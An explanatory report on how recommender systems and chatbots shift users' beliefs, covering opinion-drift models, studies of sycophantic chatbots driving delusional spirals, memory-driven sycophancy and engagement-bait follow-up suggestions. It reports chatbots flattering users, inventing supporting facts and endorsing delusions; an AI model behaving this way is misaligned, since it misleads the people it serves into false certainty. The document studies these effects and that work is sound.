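The weights α, β and γ are nonnegative and add up to 1. α measures how strongly her initial opinion pulls her back, β how much of her current opinion she keeps, and γ how far one headline moves her opinion.

Take α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, which leaves β = 0.93, and suppose she starts at 0 and the app shows her only positive headlines. The first moves her to 0.02 and the second to about 0.039. After ten headlines she is at about 0.15, and after fifty at 0.28. She stops moving when o = 0.93·o + 0.02, which gives o = 0.02/0.07, or about 0.29.

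The resting point depends on the ratio of α to γ. If both were half as large, she would reach the same point but take about twice as long. If α were zero, she would drift all the way to +1, even if each headline moved her only slightly.

The app can record her clicks but not her opinion. She clicks on a headline with probability ½ + ½·o(t)·p(t), so when her opinion is 0.29 she clicks on 64 percent of positive headlines and 36 percent of negative ones. The app starts by showing one of each kind and then tracks which kind she clicks on more often. It shows that kind with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. Rossi and colleagues set ε at 0.05 in most of their simulations.

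With ε = 0.05, the office worker settles at about 0.26 on average if the app comes to favour positive headlines. She is just as likely to settle at −0.26, because her first few clicks depend on chance and the app builds on them. The two outcomes cancel out, so Kanwal and Tran's formula would put the app's influence on her at zero.

Readers with mild opinions can switch sides. With these weights, this can happen to anyone who starts between −0.36 and +0.36. A reader who starts at −0.3 settles near −0.47 if the app comes to favour negative headlines, but near +0.04 if it comes to favour positive ones.

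In most of their simulations, Rossi and colleagues found that the reader's opinion became more extreme than it had been at the start. The app also got more clicks from readers with extreme opinions, so it benefited from a change that nobody had designed it to cause. More randomness reduced both the change and the clicks. Their formulas give these figures for the office worker, if positive headlines win:

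| Chance of showing the less-clicked side (ε) | Average opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.5 (random headlines) | 0 | 50% |

Raising ε from 0 to 0.25 halves the shift in her opinion but eliminates three-quarters of the app's extra clicks, so a company that earns money from clicks would have little reason to do it.

### When interest grows without limit

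Rossi's reader can never go beyond 0.29, because her initial opinion holds her back. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens when nothing has to. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in one item, or one kind of item, changes each time she sees it:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

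Here μ(t) is her interest after t showings, b is a constant push, and k is the effect of her current interest on the next change. If k is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at −b/k. The office worker's opinion follows this rule when she sees only positive headlines, with k = −0.07 and b = 0.02. If k is positive, her interest normally grows exponentially. With k = +0.07, b = 0 and a starting interest of 0.1, it doubles about every ten showings and passes 80 within a hundred. If k is below −2, her interest swings more and more widely between liking and disliking.

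Jiang and colleagues also studied users who respond partly at random and keep seeing the same item forever. Suppose each showing has some chance of increasing a user's interest when it is above a certain level, and some chance of reducing it when it is below that level. They proved that, under a mild technical condition, the user's interest will eventually pass any limit in one direction or the other. Interest can meet this definition of "weak degeneracy" and still keep returning to where it started, as it would if each showing raised or lowered it on the toss of a coin.

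"Strong degeneracy" means that interest goes towards plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back. Jiang and colleagues add two conditions for strong degeneracy. Interest can't change by more than some maximum amount in a single step, and very strong liking or dislike must on average keep growing by more than some fixed amount.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user for 5,000 steps, with 100 possible items and five on display at a time. Each click or failure to click moved her interest in an item by at most 0.01. A user with an interest of 5 clicks 99.3 percent of the time, so growth beyond that, even to infinity, hardly changes what she does. It does change the range of items she sees. Four of the five recommenders they compared quickly narrowed to five items, and only the one that picked at random did not. Her interests drifted fastest under the recommender that always showed the items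 whose appeal could change most quickly, which was also the best long-run strategy for getting clicks.

Randomness reduced the drift less here than in Rossi's model. When the list of items was fixed, even random recommendations only slowed the drift. For a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, a little noise sped up the drift, because the noise sometimes led it to show her items whose appeal then grew faster. Continually adding new items stopped the drift for some recommenders, since no single item then had to appear repeatedly, but not for the two with perfect information about the user.

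Jiang and colleagues assumed in their simulations that clicking on an item and ignoring it have lasting effects that build on each other, so their results don't show that real people's interests drift without limit. They also say that the recommender can only speed up or slow down what the user's own dynamics make possible. Whether k is positive or negative for real users has to be measured in people, and it probably differs between gambling videos and recipes with leeks.

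### Where the two settle together

In practice the recommender is learning about the user while she is changing. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a common type of recommender that assumes preferences are fixed, used by someone whose preferences move towards whatever she sees. They describe each item k by a list of numbers w_k, such as how much jazz or how much singing a record contains, and describe her preferences ψ and the recommender's estimate θ of them in the same way. The recommender shows item k with a probability proportional to exp(a·w_k·θ), where w_k·θ is the predicted appeal of the item and a sets how strongly the recommender favours its best guess. After she sees an item w, her preferences become

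ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + s(t)·(w − ψ(t)),

where s(t) is her sensitivity, which shrinks over time as her tastes become more settled.

When this process stops changing, θ equals ψ, so the recommender is right about what she likes. Both also equal the average of the items it shows her, weighted by how often it shows each one. An accurate recommender may therefore have learned her preferences, produced them, or done some of both, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy alone.

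The number of possible resting points depends on a. If a is 0, the recommender picks at random and the user's preferences end up at the average of everything in the catalogue, wherever she started. If a is large enough, there can be several resting points, and her initial preferences help determine which one she reaches. In an example from Lankireddy and colleagues with three items, three users started with different preferences. They all reached the same resting point when a was 7, but different ones when a was 8.

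With two opposite items, +1 and −1, the resting points are the solutions of y = tanh(a·y), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. For a up to 1, the only solution is 0. For a = 2, there are also solutions at about +0.96 and −0.96. In that case, a user exactly at 0 would stay there, but the slightest lean to one side would grow until she came to rest near that extreme. This is a counterexample to Lankireddy and colleagues' claim that every resting point is stable, meaning that a user who starts close enough to it will move towards it.

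The model also shows that random recommendations are not a neutral baseline. If 80 of 100 articles in the catalogue favour remote work and 20 oppose it, random selection eventually takes every reader to +0.6. Rossi's random headlines leave a neutral reader neutral on average only because half of them favour each side.

### Penalising the shift

A recommender could also estimate how its recommendations will affect users and use the estimates to avoid undesirable shifts in their preferences. Carroll and colleagues proposed this in 2022, according to a summary by Lankireddy and colleagues. One way to avoid such shifts is to subtract a penalty from the recommender's score for each one it is predicted to cause.

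The size of the penalty can matter a lot. Suppose the office worker's news app can choose any value of ε from 0 to 0.5, and its score is its click rate minus a penalty proportional to how far it moves her from where random headlines would leave her. Showing her only one side raises its click rate by 14 percentage points and moves her by 0.29. If the penalty for each 0.1 of movement is less than about 5 percentage points, the app scores highest by showing only one side. If the penalty is larger, it scores highest by choosing headlines at random. No penalty of this kind makes a compromise the best choice, because adding randomness reduces the extra clicks faster than it reduces the shift. This all-or-nothing result comes from Rossi's model and may not hold elsewhere, but it could surprise a designer who hoped for a slightly more balanced feed.

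The designer would also have to decide which shifts are undesirable. A penalty on every change would make the app less likely to show the office worker good evidence that she was wrong. And the app would have to estimate her preferences from her behaviour, which is difficult. Jiang and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is the lack of a good measure of users' interests, which nobody can observe directly.

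### Users who push back

Rossi's reader changes her mind in response to every headline, even those she doesn't click on, and she never tries to resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, consider users who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. In their model, a recommendation affects a user directly only if she clicks on it. Whenever her opinion is further from her initial one than she will accept, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number. If that number is 2 and she starts by clicking on 80 percent of items, five reactions bring her down to 2.5 percent.

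They show that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are both far enough from her initial opinion, her probability of clicking falls towards zero. The recommender then no longer affects her directly, but it can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. Whether this makes her better off depends on how much she values keeping her opinion compared with enjoying the content.

This result is encouraging but relies on generous assumptions. The user has to remember what she originally thought and measure how far she has moved, which is difficult when the shifts are small and unnoticed. Her probability of clicking never goes back up, so she protects herself by more or less giving up the app. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also assume that her initial opinion counts for at least as much as her friends' current ones or, in the version without friends, her own current one. In that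 version, each step without a click therefore undoes at least half of any drift. With the weights in the remote-work example, her current opinion counts for nearly nineteen times as much as her initial one, so she would recover far more slowly.

### Many users and one feed

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users of a video feed similar to TikTok's over 1,000 steps. Users could like, dislike or ignore each video, and they watched more of a video if it matched their opinions. The recommender used each user's past behaviour and what was popular among all users. Opinions again ran from −1 to +1, and Davidson and Ye varied how many stances the videos could take.

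With only two stances, −1 and +1, opinions became highly polarised, and users gave more than 90 percent of the possible likes. With three stances, the neutral video went viral and drew opinions towards the centre. Polarisation fell with three to nine stances. With eleven or more, most users could find a video close to what they already thought, and opinions changed little.

A feed that lowers polarisation can still have more influence on its users. The feed with three stances pulled users to the centre from both sides, so its cumulative influence was greater than that of the feed with eleven stances, which left them roughly where they had started.

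With 21 stances, stronger personalisation made an initially moderate population more polarised but an already divided one slightly less so. Giving more weight to general popularity than to personal history reduced polarisation in both populations.

Some of this follows from how Davidson and Ye set up the model. Users always watch half of a neutral video, whatever their opinion, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Each video also has a large effect on opinion. In the main simulations, a half-watched video has a weight of 45 percent in the user's next opinion, compared with 2 percent for a headline in the remote-work example. When the researchers made users much harder to influence, the effects were smaller but the pattern was similar.

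### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions?

| Model | What moves the user | What holds her back | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | Every headline, clicked or not | Her initial opinion | Usually more extreme, up to a limit |
| Jiang and colleagues | Her own clicks on what she sees | Nothing, in the runaway case | Interest passes any limit |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Every item she sees | Only her falling sensitivity | One resting point or several |
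| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Items she clicks on, and friends | Her initial opinion, and clicking less | Limited drift |
| Davidson and Ye | Videos, by how much she watches | Her initial opinion | More, less or equally polarised |

Whether there is a limit to how far recommendations can shift a user's opinion depends mainly on what resists the shift. In Rossi's model, a permanent pull toward the user's initial opinion guarantees a limit, and without that pull even a weak recommender can move her to the end of the opinion scale. None of these researchers measured how strong the pull is in people who use real feeds.

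The prediction that feeds make people more extreme depends heavily on what content the feeds can recommend. Rossi's app has no moderate headlines, so it can only pull a reader towards one end or the other. In a 2023 model by Lanzetti and colleagues, content can take any position. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh describe individual opinions moving in that model while the distribution of opinions across the population could stay the same. A survey of the whole population would then find no change, although many people had changed their minds.

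A more robust result is that a recommender can change people's preferences without anyone intending it to. Lankireddy's recommender only estimates preferences, which are assumed to be fixed, and Rossi's only counts clicks. But in both cases, what the recommender shows a user affects what she will like later.

### Evidence from real feeds

There is some evidence outside the models that recommendations can change what people say they like, and that users' behavior can change what they are recommended. Adomavicius and colleagues found in 2013, according to Davidson and Ye, that the ratings a recommender displayed influenced the ratings consumers then gave. Boeker and Urman found in 2022 that liking a TikTok video, or watching at least a quarter of it, affected what the app showed next. But a loop needs both effects to continue in the same users for a long time, and it needs the change in what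 they say they like to reflect a lasting change in what they want.

The longer-term field evidence that these modellers cite is mixed and mostly older than the models. Jiang and colleagues report that in a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less diverse over time. That fits the models, though Lankireddy and colleagues add that users who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. A 2015 study found signs of political echo chambers on Twitter. But Jiang and colleagues also cite three studies from 2016 to 2018 that found evidence against filter bubbles in online news.

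In 2016, Flaxman, Goel and Rao linked online services both to greater polarisation between users and to more contact with the political side that users liked less. Jiang and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theory, because interests can become extreme even if the recommender explores at random. That is true, but it also means that a varied feed would not count as evidence against the theory. In 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that on Facebook people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political content they saw. Rossi and colleagues take this as a sign that user preferences may matter more than personalisation. However, if earlier recommendations had already shaped those preferences, comparing the effects of users' choices and the algorithm at a single moment would understate the algorithm's influence.

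A stronger test would randomly assign people to a personalised or unpersonalised feed and measure their opinions as well as their clicks over several months. Even then, a finding of no change in average opinion would not refute Rossi's model. If 1,000 neutral readers used the app in the remote-work example, about half would settle near +0.26 and half near −0.26, so their average would stay at about zero. To detect the app's influence, the researchers would have to check whether opinions had become more spread out in the personalised group than in the unpersonalised one.

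## How do a chatbot and its user shift each other's beliefs?

People often tell a chatbot what they think, whereas a news app has to infer it from their clicks. If the chatbot agrees, they may say the same thing with more confidence the next time. The extreme result is a delusional spiral, in which long conversations leave a user more and more certain of something false. The Human Line Project, which supports people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wrote *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They concluded that careful reasoning would not protect a user from such a spiral.

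### A perfectly rational user

The user in their model follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and never makes a mistake. She starts out 50 percent sure of a claim and talks to a bot about it for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her confidence. If she is 70 percent sure of the claim, she asserts it 70 percent of the time and denies it otherwise.
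2. The bot privately draws two facts about the claim. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot mentions one fact. An impartial answer reports either of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic answer reports whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to invent it. The probability that an answer is sycophantic is π.
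4. The user updates her belief as if the bot were always impartial.

Suppose the false claim is that the office worker's firm underpays her. In the first round, she says she thinks she is underpaid. The bot draws two facts, a salary survey that suggests her pay is fair and a job advert that offers more. It is equally likely to mention either if it answers impartially, but it mentions the advert if it is being sycophantic. If both facts had suggested fair pay, to be sycophantic it would have had to make something up.

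She knows that a fact like the advert turns up 3/5 of the time if she is underpaid and 2/5 of the time if she isn't, so seeing it multiplies her odds of being underpaid by 1.5 and takes her from 50 to 60 percent sure. This makes her more likely to say again in the next round that she is underpaid, and a second supporting answer would take her to 69 percent. Once the supporting answers outnumber the opposing ones by twelve, she is more than 99 percent sure.

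Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false claim at any point in the 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. They state the 50 percent figure in the last row below, and the other figures come from applying their rules directly.

| Share of answers that are sycophantic (π) | Conversations with a catastrophic spiral |
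|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.7% |
| 0.1 | at most about 3% |
| 0.5 | about 31% |
| 0.7 | about 40% |
| 1 | 50% |

At π = 1, the bot supports whatever the user has just said, so its answers contain no information about the truth. She ends up certain of whichever side her first few statements happened to favour. Half of these users are right, but only by luck. The bot has no goal of convincing her of anything, but each supportive answer strengthens the belief behind her next statement, which the bot then supports too.

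A bot can also mislead people by inventing facts at random. Chandra and colleagues tested this and found fewer spirals than with flattery at every value of π above zero. The model's rules imply that about 23 percent of users would spiral within 100 rounds if every answer were a random invention, less than half the rate with constant flattery.

Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate that π is 50 to 70 percent for real chatbots, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues ran in 2025. Those tests measured how often models gave way when users objected to an answer, which may be quite different from how often an assistant flatters someone asking about her salary. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the other settings are arbitrary too. A user who starts out more confident in the truth spirals less often, but the pattern across values of π stays the same.

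### Truthful bots and suspicious users

One remedy is to stop the bot from inventing facts, but it can still often support the user's claim by choosing which of its two true facts to mention. When the office worker says she is underpaid, which is false, at least one of the two facts supports her 64 percent of the time. That rises to 84 percent when she says her pay is fair.

The truth therefore has an advantage at the start, which is why this remedy helps. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure of the false claim that she is underpaid, she states it often enough that most of the answers she gets support it. She passes that point after getting three more misleading answers than accurate ones. If the truthful bot always flatters her, she has about a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic spiral, compared with 50 percent for the bot that can invent things. Chandra and colleagues found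 that the rate of such spirals was reliably higher than with an impartial bot even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its answers but not how often it does so, and who estimates that frequency, π, as she goes along. This helps much more. The rate of catastrophic spirals stays below 1.5 percent, judging by the chart scale reported by the advertising trade site PPC Land. When a bot flatters constantly, the user notices and learns to ignore it. Her belief then stays close to 50 percent, so the warning protects her from false certainty but doesn't help her find out whether she is underpaid.

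Flattery is harder to detect when only some answers are sycophantic. The user correctly infers that the bot is often informative and keeps learning from it, so an unlucky run of flattering answers can still mislead her. With the inventing bot, the informed user's risk was reliably above the impartial level when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and it fell when π was 0.6 or higher.

When the two remedies were combined, the truthful bot caused more spirals in a warned user than the bot that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery, which is plausible given the model's numbers. If the user's stated opinion is correct, an impartial bot's answer supports it 60 percent of the time, a truthful sycophantic bot's 84 percent and an inventing bot's 100 percent. The user therefore needs far more rounds to distinguish the truthful sycophantic bot from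 an impartial one than to distinguish the inventing bot from an impartial one.

### Influence in real transcripts

The model shows that such a loop could mislead even an ideal reasoner, but not that one occurs in real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for one in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea. Many of the delusions were about sentient chatbots or grand pseudoscientific theories.

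Mehta and colleagues then estimated how earlier delusional messages changed the log-odds that the next one would be delusional. They separated four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each to its own later messages. On each pathway, the accumulated influence z changes with every turn of the speaker whose messages the model is predicting:

z(t) = e^(−λ) · (z(t−1) + u(t))

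Here u(t) is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway and λ is the rate at which influence fades. The model multiplies z by a strength β and adds the result to the speaker's log-odds. A message's influence fades once before it affects the next message, so its effect there is β·e^(−λ), which is smaller than β.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Effect on the next message | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
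|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.76 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.95 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next message, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest on average. Mehta and colleagues compare this influence to a flywheel because it kept delusions going after users had introduced them. By these estimates, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did more to keep delusions in the conversation than sycophancy, which public debate has mostly blamed.

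The half-lives can be used to calculate how the influence of several messages adds up. With the average estimates, a chatbot has about a 7 percent chance of sending a delusional message if nothing delusional has come before. After it sends one, its influence on itself raises the chance that its next message is delusional to about 17 percent. After four in a row, the chance is about 52 percent, because the influence of the earlier messages hasn't yet faded. If the chatbot sends only one delusional message every ten turns, the influence of each has almost completely faded by the next, so the chance never gets much above 17 percent.

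Repeated messages have a weaker cumulative effect on the user than on the chatbot. An average user in this group starts at about 5 percent, which rises to about 8 percent after a single delusional message from the chatbot and to about 11 percent after an unbroken series of them. The user's own earlier messages can then raise it further.

The model fitted the transcripts much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo delusions that would have developed in the same way without them. But it shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, and a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, if a user sleeps badly for a week and keeps returning to one theory, both sides will write more about it, and the chatbot's messages will predict the user's without causing them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge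 this limit and say that an experiment designed to induce delusions would be unethical.

The labels are also imperfect. About a third of the user messages that the language model flagged as delusional were not, according to the majority view of three human raters, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that the majority considered delusional. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. The model was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional passage could have made it more likely to flag the next message, which would exaggerate the estimate of short-term influence.

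The 19 people donated their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so the estimates describe conversations that went badly wrong and can't be used to work out how often this happens. The chatbots were also unusual. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a companion study, 37.5 percent of chatbot messages credited the user or their ideas with grand significance. At least ten of Mehta's 19 participants mainly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent models by replaying conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that these models still showed delusion-linked behaviours. Several of these behaviours became more common as the history got longer.

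Mehta and colleagues' formula resets accumulated influence to zero at the start of each conversation and gives each user a fixed baseline tendency to write delusional messages. This is the model's most important limitation for studying cumulative influence over months. If a chatbot slowly changed someone's beliefs over fifty separate chats, the model would not count the change as influence.

### Memory and long histories

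If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, they can affect its later answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and Penn State, studied how this affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking an average of 90 each on subjects such as coursework, budgeting, food and travel.

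Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten personal conflicts unrelated to the students' own questions, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no chat history, with a student's full history, and with a short memory profile that a language model had written from that history. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

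| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A profile a few lines long could therefore matter much more than the two weeks of conversation it was drawn from. This may be partly because, as Jain and colleagues note, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated, artificial conversations, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

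The results were different for political explanations. The students rated how closely explanations from two of the models matched their own views. Having a chat history made no clear difference overall, but when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale.

A larger test found a smaller effect of memory. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long series of unrelated science,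 mathematics and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. So a longer context alone does not reliably make models more sycophantic.

The effect was also weaker when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with a total increase of only 2.4 points. A developer who puts a fresh summary of the user at the top of every new chat may therefore get more agreement than one who leaves the same details in an old conversation.

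*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more likely to adopt a user's position over ten turns of objections. They also became more likely to put what users wanted at that moment ahead of the users' long-term goals.

But memory can also store disagreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested software that saves information from earlier chats. With one system, Zep, the rate of sycophantic answers to moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent if the assistant had pushed back in the earlier conversation. When the stored information was accurate, the memory systems often led models to the correct answer.

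These memory experiments all measured what models wrote, not whether users changed their minds as a result. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a model over a long period may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape, but his study did not test this. Experiments that follow users of sycophantic chatbots over several weeks are better evidence of whether users' beliefs change.

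### How much of this applies to everyday questions?

The findings on memory probably carry over best, since Jain and colleagues used ordinary chat histories and common personal conflicts. An assistant that remembers the office worker may well be more likely to take her side when she asks whether a message to a colleague was too sharp. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost the same effect for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on high stakes, but they did not test low-stakes claims.

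Mehta's numbers apply least to ordinary use, because they measure how delusional messages followed one another in extreme conversations. There is no reason to expect the same strengths or half-lives in a year of questions about recipes and emails. In the ordinary conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues rated, severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare.

Chandra's loop is more general, but it requires that the user reveal an opinion, that the answer depend on it, and that the user and chatbot keep returning to the same claim. When the office worker asks what to cook with leeks, she usually reveals no opinion that the assistant could flatter. Her 300 questions about pay come much closer to meeting these conditions. The model also leaves out every other source of information, such as her sister in payroll, and its user never forgets anything.

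Its steps are also about forty times as large as the 0.01 in log-odds assumed earlier for each answer about pay. Suppose the office worker voices an opinion every time she asks about pay, the assistant always agrees, and each answer shifts her by 0.01 towards what she has just said. If these shifts don't fade, 300 answers will typically move her by about 0.44, to around 61 or 39 percent, compared with a typical shift of 0.17 from random answers. After about a thousand answers, roughly half of such users would have passed 99 percent certainty on one side or the other, whereas random answers would typically have taken them only to about 58 or 42 percent.

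This depends heavily on how much she forgets. While her belief is still near 50 percent, the assistant's agreement increases the accumulated shift by only about half a percent per answer. If 2 percent of the shift fades each time, as in the earlier example, forgetting outweighs this feedback, and her belief stays within a few percentage points of where it began.

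## Do assistants decide what their users think about?

An assistant may affect which subjects its user has opinions about even if it doesn't change her opinions. The calculations about pay assumed that 300 of the office worker's 7,300 questions would concern her salary. If the assistant first raised the subject, it influenced her before saying anything about whether she was underpaid.

Researchers who study the news call this agenda-setting, meaning influence over which topics people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them to name the key issues regardless of what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they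 sorted the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes by topic. On the main issues, such as foreign policy and law and order, the emphasis in prominent news items correlated with the voters' priorities at 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. For minor items, the correlation was 0.979.

McCombs and Shaw say that these correlations do not prove that the media set the agenda. Their table of main issues has only five entries. They also compared the voters as a group with the media as a group, so the result cannot show that any one voter took her priorities from what she read. A war could also put foreign policy at the top of both lists. The media are less likely to have been following these voters, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill.

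Agenda-setting is also cumulative. *Agenda Setting Theory*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter, attributes it to the combined effect of a very large number of messages about the same issue.

A newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, and anyone can buy a copy and measure how much space each topic gets, whereas an assistant gives each user something different in private. The Chapel Hill voters had nine main sources with somewhat different priorities, while the office worker may rely on one. But she usually chooses the first topic herself, which a newspaper reader cannot do. The assistant has most of its influence over the topic after that, when it can suggest her next question.

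### How an assistant can raise a topic

Many assistants show suggested questions under an answer, which the user can click instead of typing. Gumloop, which makes software for building AI agents, shows up to three after every response unless the customer turns them off. Gumloop's *How Do I Turn Off Suggested Follow-Up Questions in Agent Chat?* (2026) describes them as "designed to help guide the user's next question". Magier (2026) wanted Rovo, a workplace assistant from the software company Atlassian, to help people fill in a form, but found that its suggested replies drew them away from the form. Another member of Atlassian's forum told her that there was no personal setting to turn the suggestions off.

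Some systems suggest questions before the user has asked anything. *AIGQ* (2026) describes one on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a model writes the suggested search queries.

Assistants also end answers with offers to do more. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, an informal test of eight models in March 2026, found unrequested offers of related work in 6 percent of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, 18 percent from Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 percent from GPT-5.4 mini. The samples were small, at 33 to 201 answers per model. None of the answers contained a teaser like the one MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reported that month, in which ChatGPT offered to "reveal the one life changing hack you might have missed".

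The tester ran the models without a system prompt, and suspects that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt caused the teasers. The teasers had appeared in several models at once, and the tester could produce them in ChatGPT on 16 March but not on 17 March. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.3 Instant* lists an update to that model on 16 March that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" after user feedback. Whatever the exact cause, OpenAI could quickly change how ChatGPT ended its answers.

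An answer can also raise new topics without offering anything. *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density* (2026) gives the example of a request for a product recommendation, where the answer may include selection criteria, alternatives, prices, maintenance advice and caveats. The office worker's question in March about whether her colleagues felt overlooked began with a remark in an answer about the tone of a message.

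Finally, the system can start the exchange. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse for its Pro subscribers in September 2025, announcing that ChatGPT "can start the conversation". Pulse did research overnight and presented the results in the morning, on five to ten cards a day according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). At that rate, a user would see between 1,825 and 3,650 cards a year. In June 2026 OpenAI was retiring Pulse and told users to schedule a daily briefing instead. With a scheduled briefing, the user makes one request and the assistant can keep choosing topics every morning.

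### What are the suggestions for?

Companies describe the purpose of these features differently. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* gives the goal as "to balance personalization with discovery". Pulse chose topics using the user's saved memories, ratings and requests, any connected apps, and news related to subjects the user had already explored. OpenAI also said in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that the feature was not meant to keep people scrolling.

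Researchers at two Chinese companies have published more exact objectives. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained the suggestions in its assistant Cici. The training aimed to maximise the probability that a user clicks on any of three suggestions, but the researchers added rewards for variety, brevity and safety because a reward learned from clicks did not work well alone. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Alibaba. Its researchers based each suggestion's score 60 percent on a quality checklist and 40 percent on predicted clicks, and gave equal weight to a separate reward for sets of suggestions that covered different needs.

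Advertisers may have other aims. In 2024 the AI search company Perplexity began to sell sponsored follow-up questions, such as "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" (The Decoder, *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions*). The office worker might well have clicked that one. Perplexity labelled these questions as sponsored and wrote the answers itself (Search Engine Land, *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*). Its business chief, Dmitry Shevelenko, said the answer would be the same as if the user had thought of the question herself (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers*, 2024). That keeps the advertiser from shaping the answer, but the advertiser has still chosen the subject.

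Advertising has since spread to other assistants. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus as examples, and notes that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT.

### What have trials of suggestions measured?

Companies test suggestions by giving different versions to different groups of users at the same time.

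| Trial | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Versions of Cici's suggestions, each with 5% of traffic | 7 days | 34% more clicks than with a basic version |
| Liu and colleagues | Five versions, with users assigned at random | 1 week | 48% more clicks than with a basic version, 17% more than with the version in use |
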